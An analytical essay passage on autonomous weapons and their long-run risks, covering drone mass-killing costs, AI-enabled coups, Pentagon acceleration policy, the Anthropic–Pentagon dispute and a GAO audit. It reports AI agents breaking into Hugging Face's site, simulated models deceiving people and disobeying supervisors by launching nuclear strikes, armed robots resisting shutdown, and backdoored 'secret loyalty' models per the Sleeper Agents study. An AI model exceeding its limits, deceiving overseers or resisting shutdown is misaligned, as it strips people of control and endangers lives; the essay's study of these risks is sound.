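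Fedorov does seem to have misjudged one long-run question. In Večernji list's *Budućnost ratovanja* he calls autonomous weapons the new nuclear weapons and says that countries that have them will be protected. He imagined a thousand operators controlling 100,000 or more small drones, enough to stop any attack, after which tens of thousands of heavier drones could destroy the attacker's infrastructure. Herbert York would have recognised this as the fallacy of the last move, the assumption that an opponent will not respond. Russia is building such drones as well, and if two neighbours could each wreck the other, both might be tempted to strike first, as the nuclear powers were with multiple warheads. Fedorov may have been exaggerating to win support for his programme, but he didn't need to say that having these weapons makes a country safe.

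Ukraine's choices after a ceasefire will be better evidence of its priorities than anything it has done under attack. Fedorov planned to use thousands of veteran pilots to build a much larger fleet in peacetime.

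## 2020 to 2026: the argument extends to seizures of power and loss of control over AI

Fedorov wanted his fleet to protect Ukraine from Russia. The world needs security, he said in The New York Times' *Enter the killer robots*, "and only autonomous weapons can ensure it". But the fleet would still exist after the war, and somebody would have to control it. From about 2020, people who study global catastrophes argued more often that such weapons could be dangerous even without a human enemy, or if the enemy was on one's own side.

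The claim that designers neglect long-run consequences is harder to answer than the complaint that weapons malfunction, because it applies to weapons that work. An army wants drones that are cheap, obey their commander and can fight without a crew. Terrorists would also like cheap drones, a general planning a coup would like obedient ones, and an AI system that had escaped human control could use drones that needed no crew. Designers could therefore meet all the army's requirements and still make terrorism, coups and loss of control over AI more dangerous.

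Researchers often classify these dangers separately. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) put autonomous weapons under misuse, concentration of power under systemic risks, and AI systems that pursue unintended goals under misalignment. They warn that the categories overlap, and a large drone fleet could belong in any of them.

### Killing many people cheaply

A massacre with guns usually takes many gunmen, whereas one person's decision to use a nuclear weapon can kill much of a city. Campaigners for a treaty argue that small armed drones would resemble nuclear weapons in this respect if each could find and kill a person by itself. Some of them estimated in 2020 that such a drone might cost $100 to mass-produce. If delivery doubles the cost and half the drones succeed, each death costs

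$100 × 2 ÷ 0.5 = $400,

and 100,000 deaths cost $40 million. A single nuclear warhead can cost more than that, even after a country has spent billions learning how to make one.

The campaigners also thought leaders would be more tempted to use drones than nuclear weapons, because drones leave buildings standing and cause no fallout. Someone could program them to spare children or to kill only members of one ethnic group, and either might make mass killing easier to justify to those carrying it out.

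The estimate of $400 is probably too low. If a drone costs $500 and one in ten succeeds, the bottom of the range CSIS heard for unassisted drones in Ukraine, each death costs $5,000. Killing 100,000 people would then take $500 million and a million drones, about half of what Ukraine built in 2024. Some states could afford this, but hardly any terrorist group could. People under attack would also go indoors, which would make them harder to reach.

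In his 2017 essay *Nothing Wrong With AI Weapons*, Bogosian defended autonomous weapons against most of the fears about them. He had served in a field artillery unit and was starting work on a research proposal for the US Army. In the discussion below the essay, one participant objected that a bullet can already kill someone for 25 cents. Another answered that the main cost of shooting people is labour, which autonomous weapons would save. They also disagreed about whether cheap drones would help terrorists more than governments, since governments could use drones to find the terrorists' workshops. Searching for workshops might well work against a group that has to build thousands of drones in secret, but it doesn't help a minority under attack by its own government.

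### A rehearsal for more powerful AI

The same campaigners saw autonomous weapons as an early test of whether rival states can restrain AI at all. Governments negotiating over these weapons fear falling behind, keep secrets from one another, and must deal with software that is hard to predict. They would face the same problems, probably worse, with AI that could match people at most kinds of work. In 2020 most AI researchers seemed to oppose autonomous weapons and the public disliked them, so this looked like an easy place to start. An agreement would also give diplomats and inspectors some practice.

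Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to warn people about AI. That autumn he called on governments to commit to not building battlefield robots (Fortune, 2023). *Geoffrey Hinton rethinks AI’s role in warfare after Ukraine conflict* (Çıtak, 2026) reports that he told NBC News in June 2026 that the matter was "more complicated than I used to think". His reason, quoted by TechBriefly (2026), was that "Ukraine is surviving because of drones." He now found it very hard to argue that a country in Ukraine's position should refuse to use them.

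Checking compliance with an agreement would also be difficult. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors enforced a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not another that looked the same from outside. The inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from the warheads. No comparable instrument exists for software. Researchers are studying how neural networks work internally, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

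Even if states fail to agree on weapons, they might still agree on more advanced AI. States have a reason to keep drones, which give them an advantage over their enemies. But a takeover by machines would threaten everybody, as Hinton pointed out in a PBS interview in May 2023 (Bennett and Cuevas, *Godfather of AI discusses dangers the developing technologies pose to society*). He therefore thought that China, the United States and Europe could work together to prevent it, as rivals had done to make nuclear war less likely. On this view, autonomous weapons are in one respect harder to agree on, and a failure in Geneva would be weak evidence about what governments would do if they feared losing control themselves.

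### Whether robots would save lives

These dangers have to be weighed against the soldiers' lives that autonomous weapons would save. Suppose that half the people killed in a typical war are civilians, the figure Bogosian used. If machines replaced every soldier and civilian deaths per war stayed the same, each war would kill half as many people. Total deaths would then rise only if wars became more than twice as common.

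Bogosian made a more careful calculation that accounted for how governments weigh the costs of going to war. He found that robots would increase total deaths only if governments counted the difference between losing soldiers and losing comparable machines as more than a third of the total cost of a war. He thought total deaths could either rise or fall.

Wallach (2015), in *Ensuring Human Control Over Military Robotics*, had already rejected this way of arguing. He accepted that robots could save soldiers' lives, but wrote that a single war started by accident would wipe out the benefit. That depends on the war. A border clash would not cancel out decades of saved lives, though a nuclear war would cancel out almost anything. If machines save *N* soldiers in a war, but raise by Δ*p* the chance that it becomes a nuclear war killing *M* people, they cost more lives than they save when

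Δ*p* > *N*/*M*.

With 50,000 soldiers saved and a billion people killed in a nuclear war, the limit is one in 20,000. Nobody can estimate the risk of nuclear war that precisely. The result could also favour robots, if they made escalation even slightly less likely. Bogosian suggested they might, because a government can pay compensation for a destroyed machine but cannot replace a dead crew. But commanders who expect no deaths on their own side may take more chances near a rival's border.

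Bogosian also pointed out that a remotely controlled vehicle protects soldiers as well as an autonomous one. A ban on autonomy would therefore not stop leaders from going to war more readily. This seems right, since the United States flew Predators for years over countries where it would have hesitated to send troops, and people controlled every shot. But the objection does not apply to coups, because a remotely controlled drone still needs an operator who is willing to fire.

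### Ruling without the soldiers' consent

In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials detained President Gorbachev and sent troops into Moscow. Officers of the KGB's Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Refusal does not always prevent the use of force. In May 1989 the general commanding China's 38th Army declined to lead it against protesters in Beijing, and the government found other officers who would.

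A leader who wants to use force against his own people has to persuade many others to take part. Suppose that a plot needs 20 commanders, and that each has a 10 percent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is

0.9<sup>20</sup> ≈ 12 percent.

If machines let the plotters manage with only two commanders, the chance would be 81 percent. Real officers watch what the others do, so the actual difference would probably be smaller. Still, Fedorov's plan for a thousand people to operate 100,000 drones suggests how few people might be enough.

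Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, examined this danger in *AI-enabled coups*, published in 2025. They were concerned about AI in general, including systems that replace officials and engineers, and described three ways in which it could help a small group take power:

- The head of a government or an army replaces people with AI systems that are openly loyal to him. Armed robots matter most here, because soldiers are often the people best able to stop a coup.
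- Somebody gives an AI system a secret loyalty. It behaves normally in tests and in daily use, then serves its hidden master when he needs it. If AI systems help to build their successors, the loyalty could pass from one generation to the next.
- A few people have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

Davidson and his colleagues proposed that developers make AI systems refuse to help with coups, and write such limits into their contracts with governments. In 2026 Anthropic set a narrower limit of this kind when it refused to let the Pentagon use its models for fully autonomous weapons. Davidson and his colleagues also wanted independent auditors to check AI systems for secret loyalties, and armed forces to buy AI from several suppliers so that no one person could command enough machines to seize power.

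Finding a secret loyalty may be the hardest of these. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. Dividing command is easier, and governments that fear their own armies have long done it by keeping rival forces. But armies divided this way often fight badly because their units do not work together, so a country facing invasion would have good reason to put all its forces under one commander.

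If a robot can refuse orders, an enemy might trick it into refusing a lawful one. More seriously, if it is allowed to overrule its commander, people may be unable to correct it when its judgement is wrong. A robot that always obeys avoids this problem, but it would also obey a dictator. Designers have to decide how much of each danger to accept, and a requirement written for fighting an enemy doesn't help them decide.

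One of Bogosian's readers imagined a leader who loses an election but keeps control of an invincible robot army. Bogosian answered that machines capable of organising and leading large formations would need something like human intelligence, so people could expect them to have a decent moral compass. But intelligence doesn't guarantee good morals, and many intelligent officers have joined coups. Another reader replied to Bogosian that many narrow machines might do the job together without any of them being generally intelligent, which is closer to how drones are developing.

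For now, maintenance is a considerable obstacle to a coup using drones, because people have to charge, arm, repair and transport them, and those people can refuse too. A government also needs people to collect taxes and run power stations, so a ruler with a drone army would still depend on many others until AI could do their work as well. But plotters may need to hold a capital for only a few days before everyone else decides that they have won, which takes far fewer people than governing a country.

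### Weapons in the hands of a misaligned AI

Hinton explained to PBS how an AI system with a harmless goal might try to gain power without being asked to. Developers let such systems set subgoals, as a person who wants to reach the airport first looks for a taxi. A capable system would soon find that more control makes almost any goal easier to achieve. Hinton expected that it could manipulate people into handing over power.

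An AI system in a data centre has to persuade, pay or deceive people to affect the physical world, but one that directs armed machines can use force without their help. Military designers may also have reasons to give these machines a goal of self-preservation, which AI researchers fear will arise by itself. Hinton said in One Decision's *The AI threat no one knows how to stop* that anyone making a battle robot would want to give it goals like "don't get wiped out". A robot with that goal could also resist its owner's attempts to shut it down, unless its designers had very carefully separated shutdown by the owner from attack by an enemy.

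Asked in the PBS interview whether the problem was the technology or the people behind it, Hinton said that defence departments would not necessarily want to build in "be nice to people, as the first rule", and that some would rather build in killing people of a particular kind. His answer was therefore mainly about what militaries intend and less about robots that rebel. The rule recalls the first law of robotics in Isaac Asimov's stories, which forbids a robot to harm a human being, though Hinton did not mention Asimov.

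The remark does point to a difficulty in aligning a weapon. Even a rule as short as "harm nobody" is hard to build into a machine, and a weapon needs a more complicated rule, for harming some people under certain conditions and protecting everyone else. Arkin's ethical governor had relied on rules like this.

Competition adds to the danger because rivals shorten the checks. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, describe three dangers of a race between the United States and China to build AI that outperforms people at most tasks. Two are familiar from earlier arms races: either country could lose, or the race could start a war. The new danger is that both countries cut their safety precautions, as the teams do in Armstrong and colleagues' model, and people everywhere lose control to AI. Rendall and colleagues do not think that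 China is yet determined to race. If they are right, the United States could provoke China into racing by acting as though the race had already begun.

### Narrow software, and takeovers without robots

People who work with drones often find these scenarios remote from what they see. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher formerly at Ukraine's defence ministry, says in GZERO Media's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that her military contacts tell her they are "so far from real killer robots". A report that surfaced in June 2026 claimed that two years earlier, near Chasiv Yar, Ukrainian forces had tested drones that killed Russian soldiers without human oversight once switched to "Terminator mode". Nobody has confirmed the claim, according to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026). Even if the claim is true, software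 that recognises a soldier and steers towards him does not make plans or seek power.

This is a good objection to fears about the drones themselves, but it is less convincing about the software that may come to command them. Fujimoto and Benz describe products that assign tasks to drones automatically, and partnerships between weapons manufacturers and the companies that build the most advanced AI models. A Ukrainian official told AP (2026) that smart weapons could be operating together under a single system within three to five years. If a general-purpose model ran such a network, each drone could remain as simple as it is today.

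Fujimoto and Benz also cite a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, who put 12 language models into simulated crises. The models sometimes took catastrophic actions and deceived people without being told to, and some disobeyed their supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes. Models with better reasoning were not reliably safer. The usual doubts about simulated crises apply to this study too.

Bogosian objected that an AI system far more intelligent than people would not need anyone's drones, because it could manipulate people, hack computers, develop biological weapons or build its own robots. Hinton similarly warns in 24 часа's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI* that such a system might create new viruses or get into the systems that control nuclear weapons.

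To put the disagreement in terms of capability, suppose that an AI system could seize power with the help of armed machines once its ability reached a level *a*, and without them once it reached a higher level *b*. Nobody has a good way to measure either level, but keeping the system away from weapons would help only while its ability lay between them. If hacking and manipulation are as effective as Hinton fears, the two levels may be close together, and a ban on armed robots would delay a seizure of power only briefly. The ban would help much more if people can usually defeat a machine that has no physical force, because the levels would then be far apart.

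Bogosian added that a machine able to replace a soldier would be as suspicious of strange orders as a soldier, and so no easier for a hacker to take over. Later evidence counts against this. Rendall and colleagues note that people have repeatedly manipulated the most advanced AI systems into breaking their rules.

A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* argues that an attempt to seize power with AI could end in loss of control over the AI. The plotters would have to trust it to do the job, and they could not easily use other people to keep it in check, because they chose AI to avoid needing other people. If the AI had goals of its own, it could take power from the plotters just as they succeeded.

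### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026 some of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into the website of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Mediafax's *Afirmația surprinzătoare a unuia dintre „nașii AI*, Hinton compared the break-in to the Three Mile Island accident in an interview with The Guardian. He expected something like Chernobyl by the end of 2027. 444.hu's *14 hónapon belül várja az első világszintű AI-szabotázsakciót az AI alapjainak Nobel-díjas* (2026) gives his examples, neither of which involves a robot or a missile: an attack that causes a huge power cut, or one that stops payments around the world for a week.

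None of this is evidence about weapons that armies have fielded. The agents broke into a website, and the tracking software on a Ukrainian drone could not do anything like that. No one can estimate from this case how often a military system would exceed its limits, because armies use different software and safeguards.

The break-in is better evidence about supervision. OpenAI had strong reasons to keep its agents under control, but the agents still got into another company's site. In Scharre's calculation, the damage a flawed weapon can do depends on how long people take to stop it. A general-purpose model directing weapons would be much more dangerous if its supervisors were slow to notice what it was doing.

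Hinton also believes that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sam Altman understand the risks, do not care about them and would rather have the money. Altman signed a statement in 2023 that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and his company went on building more powerful models. The structural explanation predicts this. But Hinton cannot know what these men think, and the head of a company may sincerely believe that the technology will be safer if he builds it before a less careful rival does. Company leaders also differ. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on the industry to slow down and said that his company would take the first step alone.

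### What the published rules cover

The American directive on autonomy in weapons deals with parts of these dangers, though its drafters were thinking about unintended attacks.

| Danger | Nearest rule in the directive | What the rule leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Others use copied drones for mass killing | Foreign sales must go through existing export procedures | Copies that other countries or groups make themselves |
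| A small group seizes power | Designers must guard against control by unauthorised people | Orders from somebody who is authorised to give them |
| A misaligned AI gains control of weapons | Operators must be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways | A system that acts before anyone notices, or command software that is not itself a weapon |

Other laws and policies fill some of the gaps. American soldiers must refuse clearly unlawful orders, and a law from 1878 restricts the use of the army as a police force. These rules offer some protection against a seizure of power, but they depend on people carrying out orders. Several nuclear states have promised to keep humans in control of decisions to launch nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would stick to this and, like Horowitz, think that automation might appeal to weaker states. In December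 2025 Congress also told the Pentagon to set up a committee to plan for AI more advanced than any existing system, including its risks, but this does not create a test that weapons must pass.

Many requirements are secret, so the lack of a published rule does not prove that nobody has considered these dangers. It may also be reasonable to leave such dangers out of the rules for buying a particular drone. A procurement officer cannot estimate the chance that a future president will attempt a coup, and rejecting one type of drone would hardly change that chance.

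Staff officers have a further reason to stay silent about seizures of power. They write requirements for the government they serve, and an officer who proposed a safeguard against misuse by the head of state would need approval from the head of state's appointees. This reason has little to do with foreign rivals or poor foresight.

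## 2025 to 2026: the United States speeds up and auditors question its safeguards

Requirements are usually secret, so outsiders mostly have to guess what worries the people who write them. Outsiders got more evidence in 2026, when the Pentagon published a strategy that openly ranked one kind of risk above another, and auditors working for Congress asked ten military organisations what they were doing to make their AI projects safe.

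The Pentagon had already begun to reduce its checks. In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the staff of the independent office that oversees weapons testing by about half, to 46 people, saying it duplicated other offices' work. The department's Chief Digital and AI Office is responsible for both spreading the use of AI and keeping it safe. In August the department made the office report to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The under secretary, Emil Michael, has argued that the military uses too little AI (Annett and Giordano 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*).

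### The January memo

On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon issued three memos on AI, data and innovation, and Hegseth gave a speech about them three days later, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). In the AI memo, the Department of War (2026), the administration's new name for the Defense Department, said it aimed to become an "AI-first" force.

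Hegseth started seven projects. Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to find new ways of fighting with AI. Agent Network develops AI agents that help manage battles, from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution", the military's term for carrying out the steps of an attack. Open Arsenal aims to turn intelligence about an enemy into weapons "in hours not years". Each project had six months to show a first result, and its leader has to report on its speed every month. Hegseth also wanted soldiers to have the newest commercial AI models within 30 days of their public release.

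He wrote that military AI is a race, that "speed wins", and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Earlier officials had rarely been so direct. He did not define alignment, but if he meant what AI researchers mean by it, he had considered the danger Wiener raised in 1960, that machines might pursue the wrong goal, and judged it a smaller risk than moving too slowly.

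Even if he was right overall, it doesn't follow that tests should be shorter. Suppose that falling a year behind would cost the country 100 points, and fielding an untested system would cost it 30. Delay is then the bigger danger. But a two-week test costs only

100 × 2/52 ≈ 4 points

in delay, and if it halves the danger from the system, it saves 15. What matters is how much one more test costs and how much harm it prevents. The answer will be different for a program that drafts letters and a program that helps to pick targets, and Hegseth's rule covers both.

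He listed testing, evaluation and certification among the areas where officials must remove "blockers", and told Michael to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not found in a statute. Directive 3000.09 is a Pentagon policy, not a statute, but the memo does not mention it, so it is unclear whether the board could waive the senior review of an autonomous weapon. The deputy secretary could already waive that review in urgent cases, so the new power may matter less than it seems. Still, the same under secretary now supervises both the board and the office that is supposed to keep AI safe.

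The memo's measures of success are how fast systems are deployed, how much people use them, and how they affect missions. The public text has no measure of accidents or of what rivals build in response. Project Grant, another of the seven projects, may involve studying how adversaries react, because Hegseth wanted it to replace "speculation" about deterrence with pressure that has interpretable results. But he described the project in a single sentence, and further plans are in classified annexes.

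The armed services wrote similar strategies of their own. In April the Department of the Air Force's *DAF releases data, AI strategies to accelerate military dominance* announced plans for an advantage in decision-making over "near-peer adversaries". Hung Cao, the acting Navy secretary, wanted to "out-learn and out-fight any adversary", according to the U.S. Navy. Soldier Systems (2026) reported that by October a Pentagon organisation that supports Project Maven's software had the mission of creating an "SI-First" military, where SI stands for super intelligence. These announcements fit the critics' first claim, that designers attend mainly to human adversaries. But such announcements are partly advertising, and people who talk about beating an enemy may also worry about other things.

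### The case for speed

The slogans about speed rest on a reasonable argument. Commercial AI improves so quickly that a model could be obsolete before the Pentagon finishes the paperwork. In his January speech, quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, Hegseth complained of "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years". Soldiers may die because they lack a tool that already exists, as they did in Iraq. GAO agrees that America's adversaries are investing heavily in military AI. If better weapons deter a war, they also prevent the accidents and escalation it would have brought.

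Speed can make software safer. Parnas pointed out in 1985 that programmers make software reliable mainly by using and correcting it, and Hegseth wanted soldiers to try new systems and report back within days. Soldiers who test a planning tool this way in an exercise will probably find more faults than a committee would. But the method works badly for a rare fault that kills people the first time it appears. Fast updates also carry each new flaw to every unit at about the same time, which is the danger Scharre described in 2016.

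Hegseth urged speed even though he wrote that the United States is ahead in the race. A big lead would be a reason to test more, as in Armstrong and colleagues' race model. His urgency makes more sense if the lead is small or shrinking, but he gave no public estimate of its size.

Tests do not always cause the delay, either. In a December 2025 report, GAO compared the Pentagon's testing policies with those of companies that bring complex products to market quickly. MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports that these companies involve testers early, test repeatedly, use digital copies of the product and keep asking users what they think. The Pentagon had largely left these practices out of its policies for the programmes on which it spends most of its weapons budget. It agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The Pentagon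 could start to speed up by testing earlier, when faults are cheap to fix, as the Army had learned from its problems with Patriot.

### Anthropic's refusal and OpenAI's agreement

The January memo also required the Pentagon's AI contracts to permit "any lawful use" within 180 days. Hegseth did not want suppliers to restrict what the military could legally do with their models. Anthropic refused to lift its limits on fully autonomous weapons and surveillance. In late February, Hegseth directed his department to designate the company a supply chain risk, Transformer reported. The label is meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage American systems. Anthropic also lost a $200 million contract, according to Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections*.

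Anthropic did not oppose autonomous weapons in principle. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that they "may prove critical for our national defense" and that he had offered to help the Pentagon make them more reliable. The company also reportedly made a pitch in a $100 million Pentagon competition for voice-controlled drone swarms. Amodei objected that the best current models are too unreliable to run a fully autonomous weapon and would endanger soldiers and civilians. He has often warned about more distant dangers, but the reason he gave for this refusal, the best known by a designer in these years, was the risk of unintended engagements.

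Hours after Hegseth's order, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon that contained similar-looking limits, including a ban on using its technology to direct autonomous weapons. OpenAI said it could enforce this by keeping its models in data centres, because a weapon that fights by itself needs a model on board. Anthropic disagreed, since networks can connect drones to data centres during a battle, and armies will want to keep that connection for as long as possible.

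OpenAI also promised that a human would approve high-stakes decisions, but only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 does not require anyone to approve each strike, so the promise does not require it either unless another rule does. OpenAI said its classifiers, programs that monitor how people use a model, would help enforce the terms. A person familiar with the negotiations told The Verge that a classifier could not tell whether anyone had reviewed a target before a strike, and would not be allowed to block an attack the government considered legal. The full contract might contain stronger terms than the published extracts. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told his staff that they "do not get to make operational decisions".

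The Pentagon has a good democratic argument for its position. Voters can remove a government but not a company, and a commander cannot plan a campaign if a supplier might object halfway through. The argument is strongest where the law already sets adequate limits. But American law has few rules specific to autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon can rewrite the main policy on them.

The episode's evidence about incentives supports the structural explanation. Two companies announced similar limits, and the one that insisted on them lost its contract while the other gained an agreement. Other suppliers could see that insisting on limits might lose them a contract. The comparison is imperfect because the terms differed and personal hostility may have played a part.

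Anthropic challenged the designation in court. On 13 October 2026 it asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear the case, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Companies usually make such a request after a smaller panel of judges has ruled against them, so a panel had probably let the designation stand.

### From approving attacks to supervising them

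In mid-2026 the American armed forces changed their doctrine, the guidance for commanders on how to fight. The Russian news site Life.ru reported that the new version allows for a move to systems in which AI starts an action and a person supervises. According to the doctrine, the armed forces may have to begin using fully autonomous systems because future fighting may be too fast for the present arrangement and adversaries are making progress in AI. A representative of the Joint Chiefs of Staff said the changes followed years of work, and a Pentagon official said the technology now in use does not select and attack targets by itself.

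That assurance cannot be true of every American weapon, since the Phalanx gun has been able to do this since 1980. Perhaps the official meant systems that use modern AI. Directive 3000.09 has already allowed autonomous weapons since 2012, with a review for most of them. The doctrine adds that commanders should expect to need them.

The paper's point about adversaries is close to what Robert Work predicted in 2016, and it fits the structural explanation. But its point about speed weakens the safeguard it kept, because a battle that moves too fast for a person to approve each attack may well move too fast for a supervisor to stop a wrong one.

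Hegseth also wanted an organisation to buy and use such weapons in large numbers. In the spring he told a House committee about plans for a "sub-unified" command for autonomous warfare within an existing command. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch told Common Dreams that his focus on "maximum lethality" was incompatible with protecting civilians. On 30 September Hegseth announced a larger Autonomous Warfare Command, which would have a four-star commander and some of the powers of a separate armed service.

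Vincent (2026) reported the command's mission and timetable in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*. The command will bring the armed forces and industry together "to rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities", keep adapting them, and deliver lasting combat power "while winning the cost exchange". The cost exchange compares what each side spends. A navy that destroys a $50,000 drone with a $1 million missile loses the exchange because it spent 20 times what the drone cost.

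The command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The planning team, led by Owen West, a former Marine and energy trader, gave itself until 31 December 2026 to discuss the command's powers with Congress and until 7 January to propose a commander to the president. A new combatant command requires legislation, but West and his deputy wrote that Hegseth "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not act. Congress may therefore be able to slow the plan but not stop it.

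Like the managers of Replicator, West has a deadline and a mission that stresses quantity and cost. The mission is one sentence long, which leaves no room to list safeguards, and nobody has announced that the command's weapons will be exempt from Directive 3000.09. Pressure on the safeguards will come later, when a review threatens to make West miss the deadline.

Hegseth called the planning effort Project Agincourt, after the battle of 1415 in which English longbowmen defeated a larger, armoured French army. Vincent points out that France eventually won the war. By 1453 it had excellent artillery, and the longbow no longer decided battles. Herbert York's "fallacy of the last move" would fairly describe the lesson Hegseth drew.

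### What ten organisations told the auditors

GAO published its report on "responsible AI", the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy, on 14 October 2026. It is the best direct evidence about designers, because GAO asked ten military organisations the same questions about one AI project each. The Russian article *Пентагон намерен внедрить ИИ в бронетехнику и морские беспилотники*, published by AiF, describes many of the projects. The Army wanted sensors on a new infantry fighting vehicle to detect and track enemy drones. The Navy was teaching uncrewed vessels to recognise targets, and Special Operations Command was developing CHAOS, a system to let air and sea drones from different manufacturers work together autonomously. Other projects were for analysing satellite images, tracking objects in orbit, or helping small Marine units make decisions.

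EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) and KJZZ give the main results.

| Subject | Answers from the ten |
|---|---|
| Risks in operational use | 6 had identified some, 4 had not |
| Requirements | 4 said that none matched the responsible-AI tenets |
| Continuous monitoring after fielding | 7 expected it, 3 did not know |
| Oversight bodies | 9 had set them up or begun to |
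| Oversight activities | 7 had taken steps towards them |

The answer about requirements matters most for weapon design, because nobody has to deliver a safety feature that is missing from the requirements. The six tenets come from a 2021 memo and cover subjects such as oversight, verification and monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, explained that the tenets are not binding rules, so the four projects had not broken any.

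The answers about risk are harder to interpret, because an official who found risks may have looked more carefully than one who found none. The totals also don't show whether the four projects with unmatched requirements were among the six that had identified risks. If all four were, their designers knew of risks and still left the tenets out, which would favour the structural explanation. If none were, their designers may not have seen any risk, which would favour the foresight explanation.

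The evidence about staffing is clearer. In 2023 the Pentagon authorised ten posts for its responsible-AI division, including one for an ethicist. By February 2026 it had filled three, and officials said they were unlikely to fill the rest during the reorganisation. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's 2022 plan were unfinished in April 2026.

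Bot Mutiny reports that the Marine Corps told GAO it could not get the responsible-AI tools on classified systems. The Air Force complained that companies did not disclose enough about the data and algorithms behind their models, which makes it hard for a buyer to find out why a model fails.

The Pentagon did badly here on the modest test of whether designers kept to standards they had accepted. It had decided it needed ten people and employed three. This fits the structural explanation and resembles Eden's account of fire damage. But the Pentagon completed 35 of its 64 tasks, and most of the ten organisations had at least started on oversight.

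The survey has considerable limits. It covered only ten of the 378 projects that officials had counted by February 2026, and they thought the true number was higher. Even if GAO had picked the ten at random, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere between about 12 and 74 percent. GAO warned against generalising from them. Some projects were at an early stage, when not knowing about later monitoring is more excusable, and several were analysis tools that do not attack anything. The officials answered between June and August 2025, so the results cannot show what the January memo changed. They were also describing their own projects, which probably made their answers slightly more favourable.

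More importantly for the critics' argument, GAO did not ask about long-run consequences. It asked about risks in operation, requirements and oversight, but not about who might copy a system, how a rival would respond, or whether a government could misuse it at home. The tenet about working with allies on international norms comes closest to these issues. An office with three people may have little time for such questions, though the survey doesn't show this.

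GAO also defended safety largely as a way to adopt AI faster. According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, it argued that responsible practices help soldiers adopt AI quickly and confidently, and it warned that the gaps could slow fielding. This is a sensible way to persuade a department in a hurry, but it gives no reason to accept a safeguard that would delay a good weapon in order to protect people in another country.

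GAO recommended that the Pentagon give the council a written charter and deal with the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both but had done neither by 22 October, a GAO representative told NPR.

### What Congress has considered

Three Democratic senators, Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons, wrote in a letter of 21 September that they feared officials were putting rapid adoption and experimentation ahead of "effective governance". Military Times reported that Reed has called for standards and "rules of the road" in law. The Republican congressman Don Bacon also raised concerns about governance, saying at a hearing in May 2025 that the Pentagon often struggles with "too little clarity in who is responsible for what". GAO has asked Congress to consider requiring the Pentagon to act on two earlier GAO recommendations by settling who does what in AI and identifying its AI workforce.

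Congress already requires the Pentagon to report changes to Directive 3000.09 and, until the end of 2029, to report regularly on the autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. These rules let legislators ask questions in time, but they do not stop a weapon. *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* (Price, 2026) reported in October that Congress was considering at least some further safeguards for autonomous systems. FedScoop's *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years* reports that GAO's plan for 2027 to 2032 includes the risks of autonomous systems, so a future audit might fill the gap in this one.

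### China and Russia

American officials justify moving quickly by pointing to what their adversaries are doing. Transformer reports that China is training autonomous drones and robots. In a 2019 defence white paper, the Chinese government predicted that "intelligent" warfare was on the horizon, and its military has since displayed uncrewed aircraft, vehicles and submarines at parades. Observers can learn very little from a parade about whether these machines can choose a target.

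China's public position on controls is in one respect more far-sighted than the American rules. In a 2021 paper for other governments, China asked countries, especially the major powers, not to seek absolute military advantage through AI. It warned about miscalculation, escalation and damage to the strategic balance, and asked that people remain able to suspend a weapon at any time. Neither Directive 3000.09 nor the January memo contains checks on most of these dangers. But the paper is only advice, to China as well as to other countries. China has published no equivalent of Directive 3000.09, so outsiders cannot tell whether a Chinese engineer has ever had to change a design because of the paper.

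Some Chinese specialists share the concerns. Sam Bresnick, a researcher at Georgetown University, read articles in Chinese military journals and reported in 2024 that the writers doubted the reliability of AI systems and feared the systems could cause escalation. People on both sides have apparently foreseen the danger, while each government cites the other's progress as a reason to continue. That would fit the structural explanation, although the journal writers are not the officials who approve weapons.

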